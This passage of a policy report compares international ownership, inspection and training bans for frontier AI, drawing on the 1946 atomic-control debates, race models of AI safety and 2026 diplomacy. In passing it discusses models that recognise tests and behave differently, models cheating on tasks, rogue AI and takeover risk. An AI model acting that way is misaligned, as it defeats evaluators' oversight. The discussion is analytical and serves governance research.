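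These powers are stronger than METR's but narrower. They give the Commission authority over companies that sell models in Europe, but not over a foreign government's secret programme. They also may not cover everything those companies do. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to testing models before release, which is when the break-in at Hugging Face happened.

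### The objections of 1946

The consultants' objection that inspection would need too many people is weaker for frontier AI. Only a few companies do the largest training runs, and METR answered a difficult question about one of them with fewer than three full-time staff. Fifty inspectors at each of the five leading AI companies would total 250, fewer than the IAEA employs. The objection applies again if inspectors have to supervise the everyday use of models. No human staff could read millions of exchanges, so inspectors would have to rely on automatic checks.

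The prediction that inspection would attract only dull or unsuitable people also looks wrong for AI. The assessors do original research, and METR and Transluce do their embedded work without payment from the companies. The consultants expected inspectors and operators to dislike each other, but the greater danger now is that they become too friendly, as Gyges complains METR and Anthropic are. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include sensible precautions against this, such as disclosures of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

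It is less clear whether inspectors would have enough expertise. The consultants believed that only people who developed the technology could control it. An evaluator working inside Anthropic can learn about new methods from the people who invent them, without owning the company or training a rival model. But an inspector who lost that access would soon be guessing, and would struggle to design good tests for models that nobody outside the company had seen.

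Secrecy is a much stronger objection to inspection for AI than it was for uranium. An inspector at an enrichment plant might learn industrial secrets but couldn't steal the plant itself. An AI laboratory's most valuable possessions are its weights, which a thief can copy, and its methods, some of which an expert could remember and write down on a page. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence even though it had invited METR in, so it would be very unlikely to show the same evidence to inspectors from China. This is why so much of the research concerns machines that output only a "pass" or "fail". It is also why inspection between rivals depends on technology that isn't ready, although trusted outsiders could begin inspections this year.

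The pace of change is also a greater problem now. The consultants feared that a new enrichment method would make inspectors' knowledge obsolete, but uranium itself would not change. In AI, the methods, chips and models all change within a year or two, so a test or a compute limit can be out of date before governments have agreed on it. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a difficulty uranium never posed. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Inspectors will therefore need to keep improving their methods just to know as much about the next models as they know about the present ones.

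## Would international ownership reduce the risk of misaligned AI, or only races and misuse?

International ownership could make misaligned AI less likely, mostly by giving developers more time and less reason to cut corners. They would still have to work out how to build a very capable system that does what they intend. In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* maintained that dangerous atomic activities were "far less dangerous" when an international organisation carried them out for all nations. That is reasonable for uranium, which has no aims of its own, so the plan only had to control people. A misaligned AI system would pursue the wrong aims whoever owned it, and international managers could lose control of it just as a company could.

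Ownership could still help by ending the race that tempts developers to skimp on safety, keeping model weights away from people who would misuse them, or letting developers build the system differently. The argument about races is the most developed, because researchers have modelled it mathematically.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

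A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill decides the race, so a team gains little by taking risks.

The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. A team that cuts s by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

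se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. Two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.2 would choose s = 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. Five such teams would choose 0.24, and the chance would be 76 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
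|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 per cent | 19 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20 per cent | 44 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

The danger grows with the number of teams and with their enmity. But adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When the importance of skill (µ) is 4 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

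A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions, so inspectors who told every laboratory how its rivals were doing, without limiting any of them, might make the race more dangerous. However, the teams in this model choose only once and can't make agreements. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. Information about rivals is probably useful to developers who have agreed to slow down, because it lets them check that the others are doing so.

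There is some evidence that developers behave like the teams in the model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials might likewise tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought falling behind was unacceptable.

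Two firms may keep racing even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop AI, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). The paper also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slowing development so that safety work could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies supported the idea.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. A joint project that left its rivals in business would add a team instead. In the table's case of two bitter rivals who know only their own capabilities, a third team raises the risk from 33 to 50 per cent. A project with no rivals would choose s = 1, which eliminates the risk only because the model assumes that complete precautions always work.

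### The risk that care cannot remove

Suppose instead that a developer who takes every known precaution is still left with some risk, r. The chance of success is then s(1 − r), and

total risk = 1 − s(1 − r).

The following figures for r are invented. If r is 0.3 and racing developers choose s = 0.6, the total risk is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58 per cent. An exclusive project that took full care would reduce it to 30 per cent. If the project, having no competitors, also waited while research lowered r to 0.2, the risk would fall to 20 per cent.

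| Risk left after full care | s = 0.6 | s = 0.8 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3 | 58 per cent | 44 per cent | 30 per cent |
| r = 0.2 | 52 per cent | 36 per cent | 20 per cent |

In this example, ending the race helps more than the extra research, but it can't bring the risk below r. A high r also wouldn't make racing teams more careful. It reduces the value of winning and the loss from carelessness in the same proportion, so it cancels out, and the two teams with µ = 1.2 still choose 0.6. Teams in the model can't refuse to build.

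No one knows how long it would take to lower r, the risk of misalignment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that this risk falls exponentially with time, and faster if developers spend more on safety, though with diminishing returns. If three years of research brought r down to 0.3, a steady exponential decline would bring it to 0.2 after four years, 0.1 after nearly six and 0.01 after about eleven and a half. Real research could stall for years or advance suddenly.

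An exclusive project would get this time only if outsiders also stopped. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause on others, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. At the rate in the example, six months would lower r from 0.30 to only about 0.25, and two years to about 0.13. An international project could therefore do much more about misalignment if China took part.

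*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument using a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, safety research extends the range of systems that people can build safely, evaluation shows whether the most capable systems are still within that range, and restraint keeps them there. Racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. It also makes evaluation less useful, because discovering a danger does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping. One reply is that stopping all development might slow safety research too, since researchers need capable systems to study, but they could still learn a good deal from existing ones.

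### Guarding the weights

A single project would have fewer systems to defend than several companies, and governments would probably help defend them. MacAskill, in his plan for Forethought, expects a monopoly to make the weights easier to secure, but worries that they could be less secure in a project involving several countries than in a purely American one. Better security would also reduce the risk of misalignment, because a thief might use a stolen model to build a more advanced system less carefully.

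Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) leaves open whether centralisation would prevent theft. A single project would be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might begin sooner, before its defences were ready. If it were much larger than the separate projects combined, it might also have more people and buildings to protect. Centralisation would probably stop some of the weaker thieves, but China has more resources than most attackers and would have a stronger motive to break in.

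Hausenloy and colleagues are more confident that a large project can keep secrets. They cite the American bomb project, whose nature the army concealed from 1942 to 1946 even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the army hid the bomb from the American public more successfully than from the Soviet Union, whose spies at Los Alamos learned a great deal about it.

A locked-down project could still misuse its own AI. The 2024 Forethought note warns that someone inside might secretly make the system loyal to a particular person or group. With no competing projects, fewer independent experts could discover this.

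### Designs that would lose in a market

A laboratory without competitors, such as MAGIC, could choose safer kinds of AI even if they would struggle to find customers. Hausenloy and colleagues use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safer. For example, connecting a system to the internet makes it more useful, so a company that refuses to do it may lose business. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, similarly observes that an AI that can't act autonomously would be safer but have far fewer commercial uses. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet that their preferred designs would work.

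Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes an international project that would limit the most dangerous AI capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and promote ones that could help people manage the risks, such as forecasting. This approach would work only if developers could improve the helpful capabilities without also improving the dangerous ones, which is uncertain.

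The project could also adopt stricter working rules. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several for an AGI project controlled by the US government, without taking a position on whether there should be one. An international project could copy most of them:

- Technical teams report regularly, whenever they increase a model's effective compute by a set factor, and whenever it shows a capability on a list of warning signs.
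- Any member of the technical staff can have a training run stopped immediately. The person on duty to carry out the order stays away from the model, so that it can't manipulate them.
- Increasingly senior people must approve the pause as it gets longer.
- Before training a model, using it internally or giving it new permissions, the team presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe.
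- A board of technical experts must approve the step by a supermajority.

The right to stop a run resembles the cord Toyota's workers can pull to halt a production line. A saboteur could use it to interrupt the project, but only briefly unless senior staff agreed. These rules would mainly raise s, by making people more likely to notice a danger and act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A private company could adopt the same rules, but every pause would help its competitors.

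### Proceed with care, or stop

How much good an international owner could do depends heavily on r. If r were 0.02, raising s from 0.6 to 1 would reduce the total risk from 41 to 2 per cent. If r were 0.9, the same change would reduce it only from 94 to 90 per cent, which is still too high to justify anyone building the system.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose barring MAGIC from building more capable models until it has proved its current ones safe, so it might spend years without advancing. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought sets a lower standard. It requires extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control, and a policy for scaling up safely, approved by members holding two-thirds of the votes.

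MacAskill values a monopoly because it would give time to slow down, but fears that a multinational project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, and that incompetence could lead to an AI takeover. Going by the earlier table, a clumsy project with s at only 0.8 would face a 36 per cent risk even after research had lowered r to 0.2. That is much lower than the race's 58 per cent, but higher than the risk for a careful project that had gained no extra time.

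Scher and colleagues prefer a halt because they think no one, including an international body, yet knows how to align a superintelligence. Developers don't write a model's goals into its code, and researchers can't read its weights well enough to predict what it would do in a new situation. Developers haven't yet solved easier problems, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards or models from cheating on tasks. Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI could quickly do the remaining alignment research. An early AGI might not be capable or trustworthy enough, and a more capable one would be more dangerous to build.

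Expert estimates don't establish how high r is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent that year. Both estimates include the danger from haste and misuse, so the risk left after full care could be lower.

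Governments could also try a halt first and a joint project later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers such a project as one way to end a halt, and finds that it would address the risks only indirectly, by letting developers devote enough resources to preparing for them. It would therefore make sense to wait until research had lowered r before starting the project, unless outsiders were about to break the halt.

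### No rival to notice a mistake

Supporters of having several developers argue that competition can improve safety because it gives companies reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research and offer safer products, at least if customers can tell the difference. The 2024 Forethought note suggests that regulation could control the worst effects of racing between Western companies. It also predicts that merging them would prompt China to speed up. It tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

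Bengio proposes a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democratic countries, mostly publicly funded and under one multilateral organisation. They would develop AI systems to defend humanity against rogue ones, and share their progress only with each other. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the others could use systems of similar ability to resist it, but there would be no such systems if a single laboratory were far ahead.

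More laboratories also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of creating a rogue AI. The chance that at least one of five does so is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 per cent.

The network would then be safer than a single laboratory only if the other four laboratories could contain a rogue system in more than about 78 per cent of cases. The laboratories also might not fail independently. If all five used the same flawed training method, their defensive systems could be misaligned too.

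A single project could get some of the benefits of competition by having separate teams try different approaches and look for faults in each other's work. This would be cheaper than running five frontier laboratories and would create fewer dangerous models. But the teams would share an employer and might be slow to criticise a decision its leaders had already made.

### The builder as its own regulator

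The consultants of 1946 wanted one agency to develop atomic energy and police it, so that the people enforcing the rules would understand the technology. The United States gave its own Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a similar combination of jobs in a 1954 law, which made it responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. In the 1960s, a growing number of critics complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant location were too weak, according to *Our History*, an official account by the agency's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs.

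Congress then abolished the AEC. President Gerald Ford signed the law in October 1974, and the NRC and a separate research and development agency began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The change did not prevent serious accidents. In 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the NRC afterwards paid more attention to operator training and emergency planning.

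The conflict of interest could be worse in an international AI project. The AEC's licensing decisions mostly affected other people's power stations, whereas MAGIC's managers would judge models that they had built and that member states were waiting to use. The consultants' concern about expertise still matters, because a separate regulator might not understand a new training method. The NRC shows that a regulator can employ experts without building power stations, but reactors change much more slowly than AI models.

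A closer precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Hastings-Woodhouse suggests as a model. The board has up to five expert members and oversees the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. The department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the AGI project's board binding authority over the training and internal use of the project's largest models. One team of auditors would check that staff followed the safety rules and that the rules worked, and a separate team would estimate the risk at each stage.

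The people who estimate the risks would not help decide which ones to accept. In 1983 the US National Research Council warned that putting these two jobs in separate organisations could hamper communication, so Hastings-Woodhouse recommends frequent meetings between the teams. An international project would also have to prevent its most powerful member from choosing both the managers and the board. The consultants were right that a regulator needs close contact with developers, but this arrangement could provide it without letting developers judge their own work.

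### What inspectors could do about misalignment

Inspectors could also make developers more careful without owning anything. If governments required every company to stop at the same danger signs and submit the same kind of safety case, no company would gain by doing less. Inspectors could check that each company had run the tests, listened to staff who objected and stopped when the rules required it. In the model, this would raise s while leaving several teams in place. Inspection would work best if inspectors could order a halt themselves.

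Hausenloy and colleagues argue that auditing finished models is not enough because a system might improve rapidly during training. They conclude that a central facility must do all the development. But outside evaluators can work inside a company while it is training a model, as they have begun to do at Anthropic. The risk of rapid improvement during training is therefore a reason for constant access and the power to intervene, which governments could demand without taking ownership.

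An international developer would still have advantages over inspectors, who have to examine whatever a company has built. It could choose a design that was easier to understand, run expensive experiments on its own models and delay a release without shareholders bearing the loss. But neither the developer nor the inspectors could fully trust tests that the model may recognise as tests. The developer might find more clues in the training records, but would not necessarily know how to interpret them.

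Inspection is least effective when rival governments want proof that each other's models are aligned. A secure test that reveals only a pass or fail may show whether a model can answer a set of dangerous questions, but no one has a reliable test of that kind for whether it has the right aims. A limit on training is easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips and operations without knowing the model's aims.

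## What would governments have to give up under each strategy?

Under international ownership, a country with valuable plants or data centres would have to hand them over and could no longer decide alone what happened inside them. Inspection alone would let owners keep their property, but outsiders would see things the owners would rather keep secret. In the 1940s the United States dropped the idea of international ownership of mines when mining companies objected, and the Soviet Union refused both international ownership and intrusive inspection. In 2026 no government seems to be proposing international ownership of frontier AI. Many want common standards and some form of verification, but the United States and China, which together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute, have not joined them.

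### The American retreat over mines

The consultants of 1946 wanted the Atomic Development Authority to do all the uranium mining. Mining company representatives went to see Bernard Baruch to argue against this. Wu recounts in *The Baruch Plan* that one executive expected an international administration to upset wages, annoy people and have tremendous trouble managing staff of different nationalities. Baruch's aide John Hancock, who had raised the problem of by-product uranium, also objected that international ownership would violate the rights of private enterprise.

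Baruch's team looked for milder alternatives. Countries could keep their mines and follow the Authority's "reasonable regulations", or inspectors could keep strict accounts where mining companies separated out the uranium. In his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Baruch listed the vague word "dominion" alongside ownership, licences, operation, inspection, research and management. The Authority would own uranium and thorium only after they were produced, so countries could keep their mines.

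The Americans did not retreat in this way over enrichment plants and large reactors. The federal government owned those, so no company stood to lose them. With AI, companies own nearly all the chips, data centres and models that an international body might want. The objections that mining companies raised in 1946 would now come from some of the richest companies in the world.

The American government also wanted to control when it gave up its monopoly of the bomb. The consultants at first said little about the order in which this would happen, but Acheson's committee insisted on a handover in stages. Vannevar Bush, a committee member who had directed American military research during the war, opposed giving up the monopoly in a single step. He pointed out that the United States had demobilised quickly and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

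The Soviet government had accepted the principle of stages in December 1945, mainly in return for close ties between the new UN commission and the Security Council, where it had a veto. But the principle left open when the United States would stop making bombs and what would happen to those it already had. The consultants thought the Authority would have to start by surveying the world's raw materials, so other countries might have had to admit foreign geologists while the Americans were still adding to their stockpile.

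### Ownership as a trust

In its first report, in December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission made international ownership of mines and unmined ore optional. The commission wanted at least one of its five forms of control, which did not include ownership, to apply from the moment ore left the ground until it became nuclear fuel.

The commission returned to the question of ownership in its second report, in September 1947. It had concluded that the world could not be secure if nations or individuals held property rights in nuclear raw materials, fuel or dangerous plants. To limit the agency's power, it proposed ownership "in the sense of a trust exercised on behalf of signatory States jointly". The agency would have held legal title as a trustee, bound to use the property for the benefit of the states that signed the treaty. The treaty would have tightly controlled how the agency disposed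 of its materials, and the agency would have had to agree with each country on payment for its ore.

The trust was a good answer to the fear that the agency would treat the world's uranium as its own. It offered much less to a government that wanted to run its own enrichment plant, because the agency would still have run it. Euratom, by contrast, later kept little more than title to the fuel and left its use to the holders. The UN commission's version would have required governments to give up much more, but it would also have given the agency real control.

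The second report also limited the agency's power to search for secret facilities. For some searches the agency would have needed special consent or a warrant, which a national or international court could issue if there was reasonable cause. The commission expected the agency to do much less inspecting than under inspection alone, because it would already be running the most dangerous plants. Governments would therefore have given up property partly in exchange for more privacy.

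### What Moscow refused

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected that exchange, saying that international ownership and management would lead the agency to interfere in "the internal affairs and internal life of States". In July 1946 he had already attacked inspection as a breach of sovereignty and said that no inspection could by itself guarantee peace. He considered cooperation among the members of the United Nations the only real method of control.

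Gromyko's suspicion of inspection had some basis. When the consultants presented their plan, John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, wondered whether it might be a way to change the Soviet Union's closed society. Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not think talks on atomic energy could settle the basic quarrels between the two countries. Even without knowing about this conversation, Soviet leaders could see that foreigners with a right to travel and ask questions would learn about more than uranium.

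In October 1946, Baruch answered the argument about sovereignty by saying that every treaty reduces a nation's sovereignty to some extent, and that nations sign treaties freely because they expect to benefit. In *The Baruch Plan*, Wu adds that a sovereign nation also has the right to withdraw. Withdrawal would be much easier under inspection alone. A country that leaves an inspection treaty keeps its plants and sends the inspectors home, as North Korea did, whereas one that leaves an ownership treaty has to seize plants that belong to somebody else or build new ones. Governments therefore give up less under inspection, but their neighbours have less protection if those governments change their minds.

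In 1947 the Soviet Union offered a limited form of inspection, in which inspectors could visit declared facilities at fixed intervals but could not be permanently stationed in a country. The majority on the UN commission decided that this was an inadequate basis for control, and the American government thought it amounted mostly to bookkeeping and reports. The commission also complained that the Soviet plan made almost no provision for hidden facilities, which were the greatest worry once a treaty had made open violations risky.

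The majority was right about the gaps in the Soviet offer, as Iraq's hidden enrichment programme of the 1980s showed. But the inspection system that governments later adopted for countries without nuclear weapons, and kept until the reforms of the 1990s, was much like that offer and also relied mainly on periodic visits to declared plants. If the majority had accepted something similar in 1947, weak inspection would have begun several decades earlier, though the treaty would also have had to cover two rivals that wanted to be able to make bombs.

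Moscow would not have accepted effective inspection in place of the ownership the Americans asked for. It rejected ownership completely and accepted only the kind of inspection least likely to catch a cheat. Hancock's preference for more inspection and less ownership would have pleased the mining companies without solving the problem with the Soviet Union.

The UN commission acknowledged the deadlock in its third report, in May 1948. The commission argued that secrecy about atomic energy was incompatible with lasting security, and saw no alternative to nations voluntarily sharing some of their sovereignty. The talks continued without result until November 1949, two months after the world learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

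### What governments are asking for in 2026

On 21 September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

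The appeal does not specify whether an institution that enables verification would employ its own inspectors or only write the rules for national ones. It does not mention inspecting military laboratories, searching for hidden clusters or limiting the size of training runs. It also does not propose that anyone transfer ownership of chips, data centres or models.

The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that in late 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, so the signatories together had less than 10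 per cent. Most of them were asking for limits that would fall mainly on others.

President Trump rejected international regulation of AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Britain did not sign the appeal, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

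Britain, France and Japan signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, together with Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) promises common methods for evaluating frontier models, shared reports of serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers. "Competent national authorities", or bodies they recognised, would set the standards, and national authorities would be responsible for oversight. The signatories agreed only to explore whether an international mechanism for sharing reports would help.

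The United States and China have since talked but announced little. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

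The American government is also organising its allies to protect the technology from China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, citing the Financial Times, reported in mid-November that nine governments would identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. A government with that aim would find it hard to share its best models with China in a joint project. It would also be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors unless they could work without learning how the models were made.

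### What the companies are offering

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council the day after Trump's speech. Swartz (2026) reported in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* that they urged governments to intervene instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. Their proposals centred on human control, international testing standards and preventing misuse, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN*. Amodei also asked the council to back a ban on AI bioweapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026).

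Anthropic had gone further in some of its earlier proposals. In June it published a policy framework that would let governments block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). This would be a serious concession, because an official could stop the company from selling a product it had already paid to develop. Anthropic has also proposed a global AI body, and *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) notes that the September appeal echoed the idea. OpenAI has called for the United States to lead a global effort on standards. None of these proposals would give an international body ownership of the companies' models.

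OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration, as did Microsoft, Mistral and five others. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are not among the signatories. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that OpenAI and Anthropic had just under half the chips used by the five leading developers, so the declaration leaves out just over half. Developers who signed promised to build in ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which lets them keep the terms they already set for evaluators.

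The French safety group CeSIA says the agreement lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators also suspected the two companies of trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company gains from helping to write rules it can already meet and its competitors might struggle with. The rules could still be good, though, and a power to block models could hurt Anthropic as much as anyone.

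The companies' offer partly resembles the Soviet offer of 1947. Both let outsiders examine what the owner has declared, on terms the owner has accepted, and both contain little about looking for anything undeclared. The companies are more open than the Soviet Union was in one important respect, because Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories.

### What a state would lose

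The table compares three strategies: inspection alone, a ban on large training runs, and an exclusive project that an international body owns and runs.

| What is at stake | International ownership and operation | Inspection alone | Ban on large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | The largest training clusters and the best models | None, though owners must register their chips | The models that developers would have trained next |
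| Secrets | Training methods, which the project's staff need | Whatever inspectors see or can work out | Less, since inspectors mainly need to know that no large run is under way |
| Access | International staff at the project's sites, and inspectors looking for others | Inspectors at every large cluster | Inspectors at every large cluster |
| Military freedom | No separate frontier training for the armed forces | Depends on whether the rules cover military clusters | No frontier training for the armed forces |

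Under international ownership, most of the assets handed over would come from the United States, but the amount would depend on the rule for contributions. The next table applies three invented rules to the shares of world compute in late 2025. Under the first, each country hands over a tenth of what it has. Under the other two, each country hands over whatever it has above a ceiling, set as a percentage of the world total before any transfers.

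| Rule | United States gives up | China gives up | European Union gives up | American lead over China afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of all compute | 7.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | Five to one |
| Everything above 15 per cent | 60 points | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Everything above 5 per cent | 70 points | 10 points | Nothing | None |

If each country had to give up the same percentage, China could call the rule unfair because it would preserve the American lead, which China has no reason to make permanent. A common ceiling would remove that lead, but the United States could object that it would be supplying all or most of what the international body received. Negotiators had a similar problem in 1946, when the United States had all the atomic bombs and would have had to give up the most.

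A body that took only the largest training clusters would need much less than this, because most AI chips serve ordinary customers. Countries' shares of compute will also change. Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China to spend nearly $100 billion, a ratio of about three to one. The ratio for existing compute is five to one, although restrictions on chip sales mean Chinese buyers may get less for their new spending. A treaty that fixed contributions based on one year's shares could look unfair a few years later.

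Inspection would also fall more heavily on the United States. If inspectors divided their visits to the two countries according to compute, five visits in six would be to American sites. The risk to American secrets would matter more. American laboratories are ahead, so a Chinese inspector who picked up a training method could save Chinese developers months of work, while an American inspector would usually have less to learn. China would worry that inspectors would see how well its own chips worked, which could help the United States decide what else to stop selling it. It would also worry that revealing the exact location of its data centres might help an enemy attack them. Iran now gives a similar reason for keeping inspectors out.

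A ban on large training runs would leave the United States and China with their existing chips and models. The United States could no longer use its extra compute to train larger models, but it would keep the better ones it already had. China would give up its lawful chance to catch up. The Soviet Union disliked being in roughly this position in 1946, when the American plan would have stopped it from building a bomb while the Americans kept theirs for some time. China has a stronger bargaining position than the Soviet Union had, because it already has a large AI industry and can offer to stop something that the United States fears.

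### Soldiers and spies

Military freedom may be the hardest thing for either government to give up. Under international ownership or a ban, the armed forces could use only the models that the agreement allowed. Under inspection alone, governments would probably ask for an exemption, as Euratom's members did for material meant for defence. Such an exemption would be especially damaging to AI controls, because a cluster that analyses satellite photographs can also train a frontier model. If inspectors could not enter military data centres, a government could break the rules there.

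The understanding that Bessent described would require the two countries to give up much less. A human would have to take part in military decisions, but there would be no limit on what the armed forces could train or how many chips they could use. Compliance would be nearly impossible to check, since inspectors visiting a data centre cannot tell who will make a decision in a command post during a war.

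### Countries and companies with less choice

Most other countries have no frontier developer to hand over. They would mainly give up the right to create one later, as countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. What they got in return would matter a great deal, because Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries relying on foreign models could lose access to them, receive a worse service or have their data copied. An international project could guarantee them access. Inspection alone would leave them dependent on American and Chinese companies, even if it made the models safer. The leaders who signed the September appeal seem to have had this in mind when they asked for oversight that would not make access to AI's benefits more unequal between countries.

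The European Union has more to lose than most governments. It plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips. Their combined total of at least half a million would be about half the number recorded for the United States in Abecassis and colleagues' incomplete dataset in October 2025. Europeans could use these chips to train their own frontier models under inspection alone, but not under a ban or an exclusive project. In those cases they could still run existing models, and they might offer the project a site.

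Which companies lost most under international ownership would depend on what the international body took. Taking the data centres would mainly hurt the cloud companies that own most of the machines, while taking the models would hurt OpenAI, Anthropic and the other developers, whose value depends largely on their models and methods. Governments would have to compensate the companies or seize their property. Buying just the infrastructure that American companies were expected to pay for in 2025 would cost about 600 times the IAEA's annual regular budget.

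Companies would give up much less under inspection than under international ownership, but they would still have to give staff time to the inspectors, delay some releases and accept the risk of leaks. A warrant rule like the UN commission's could help by requiring inspectors to show a court some reason for suspicion before they searched beyond the sites a company had declared. A ban would let companies keep selling their existing models but stop them from developing better ones, which is what many of their investors are funding.
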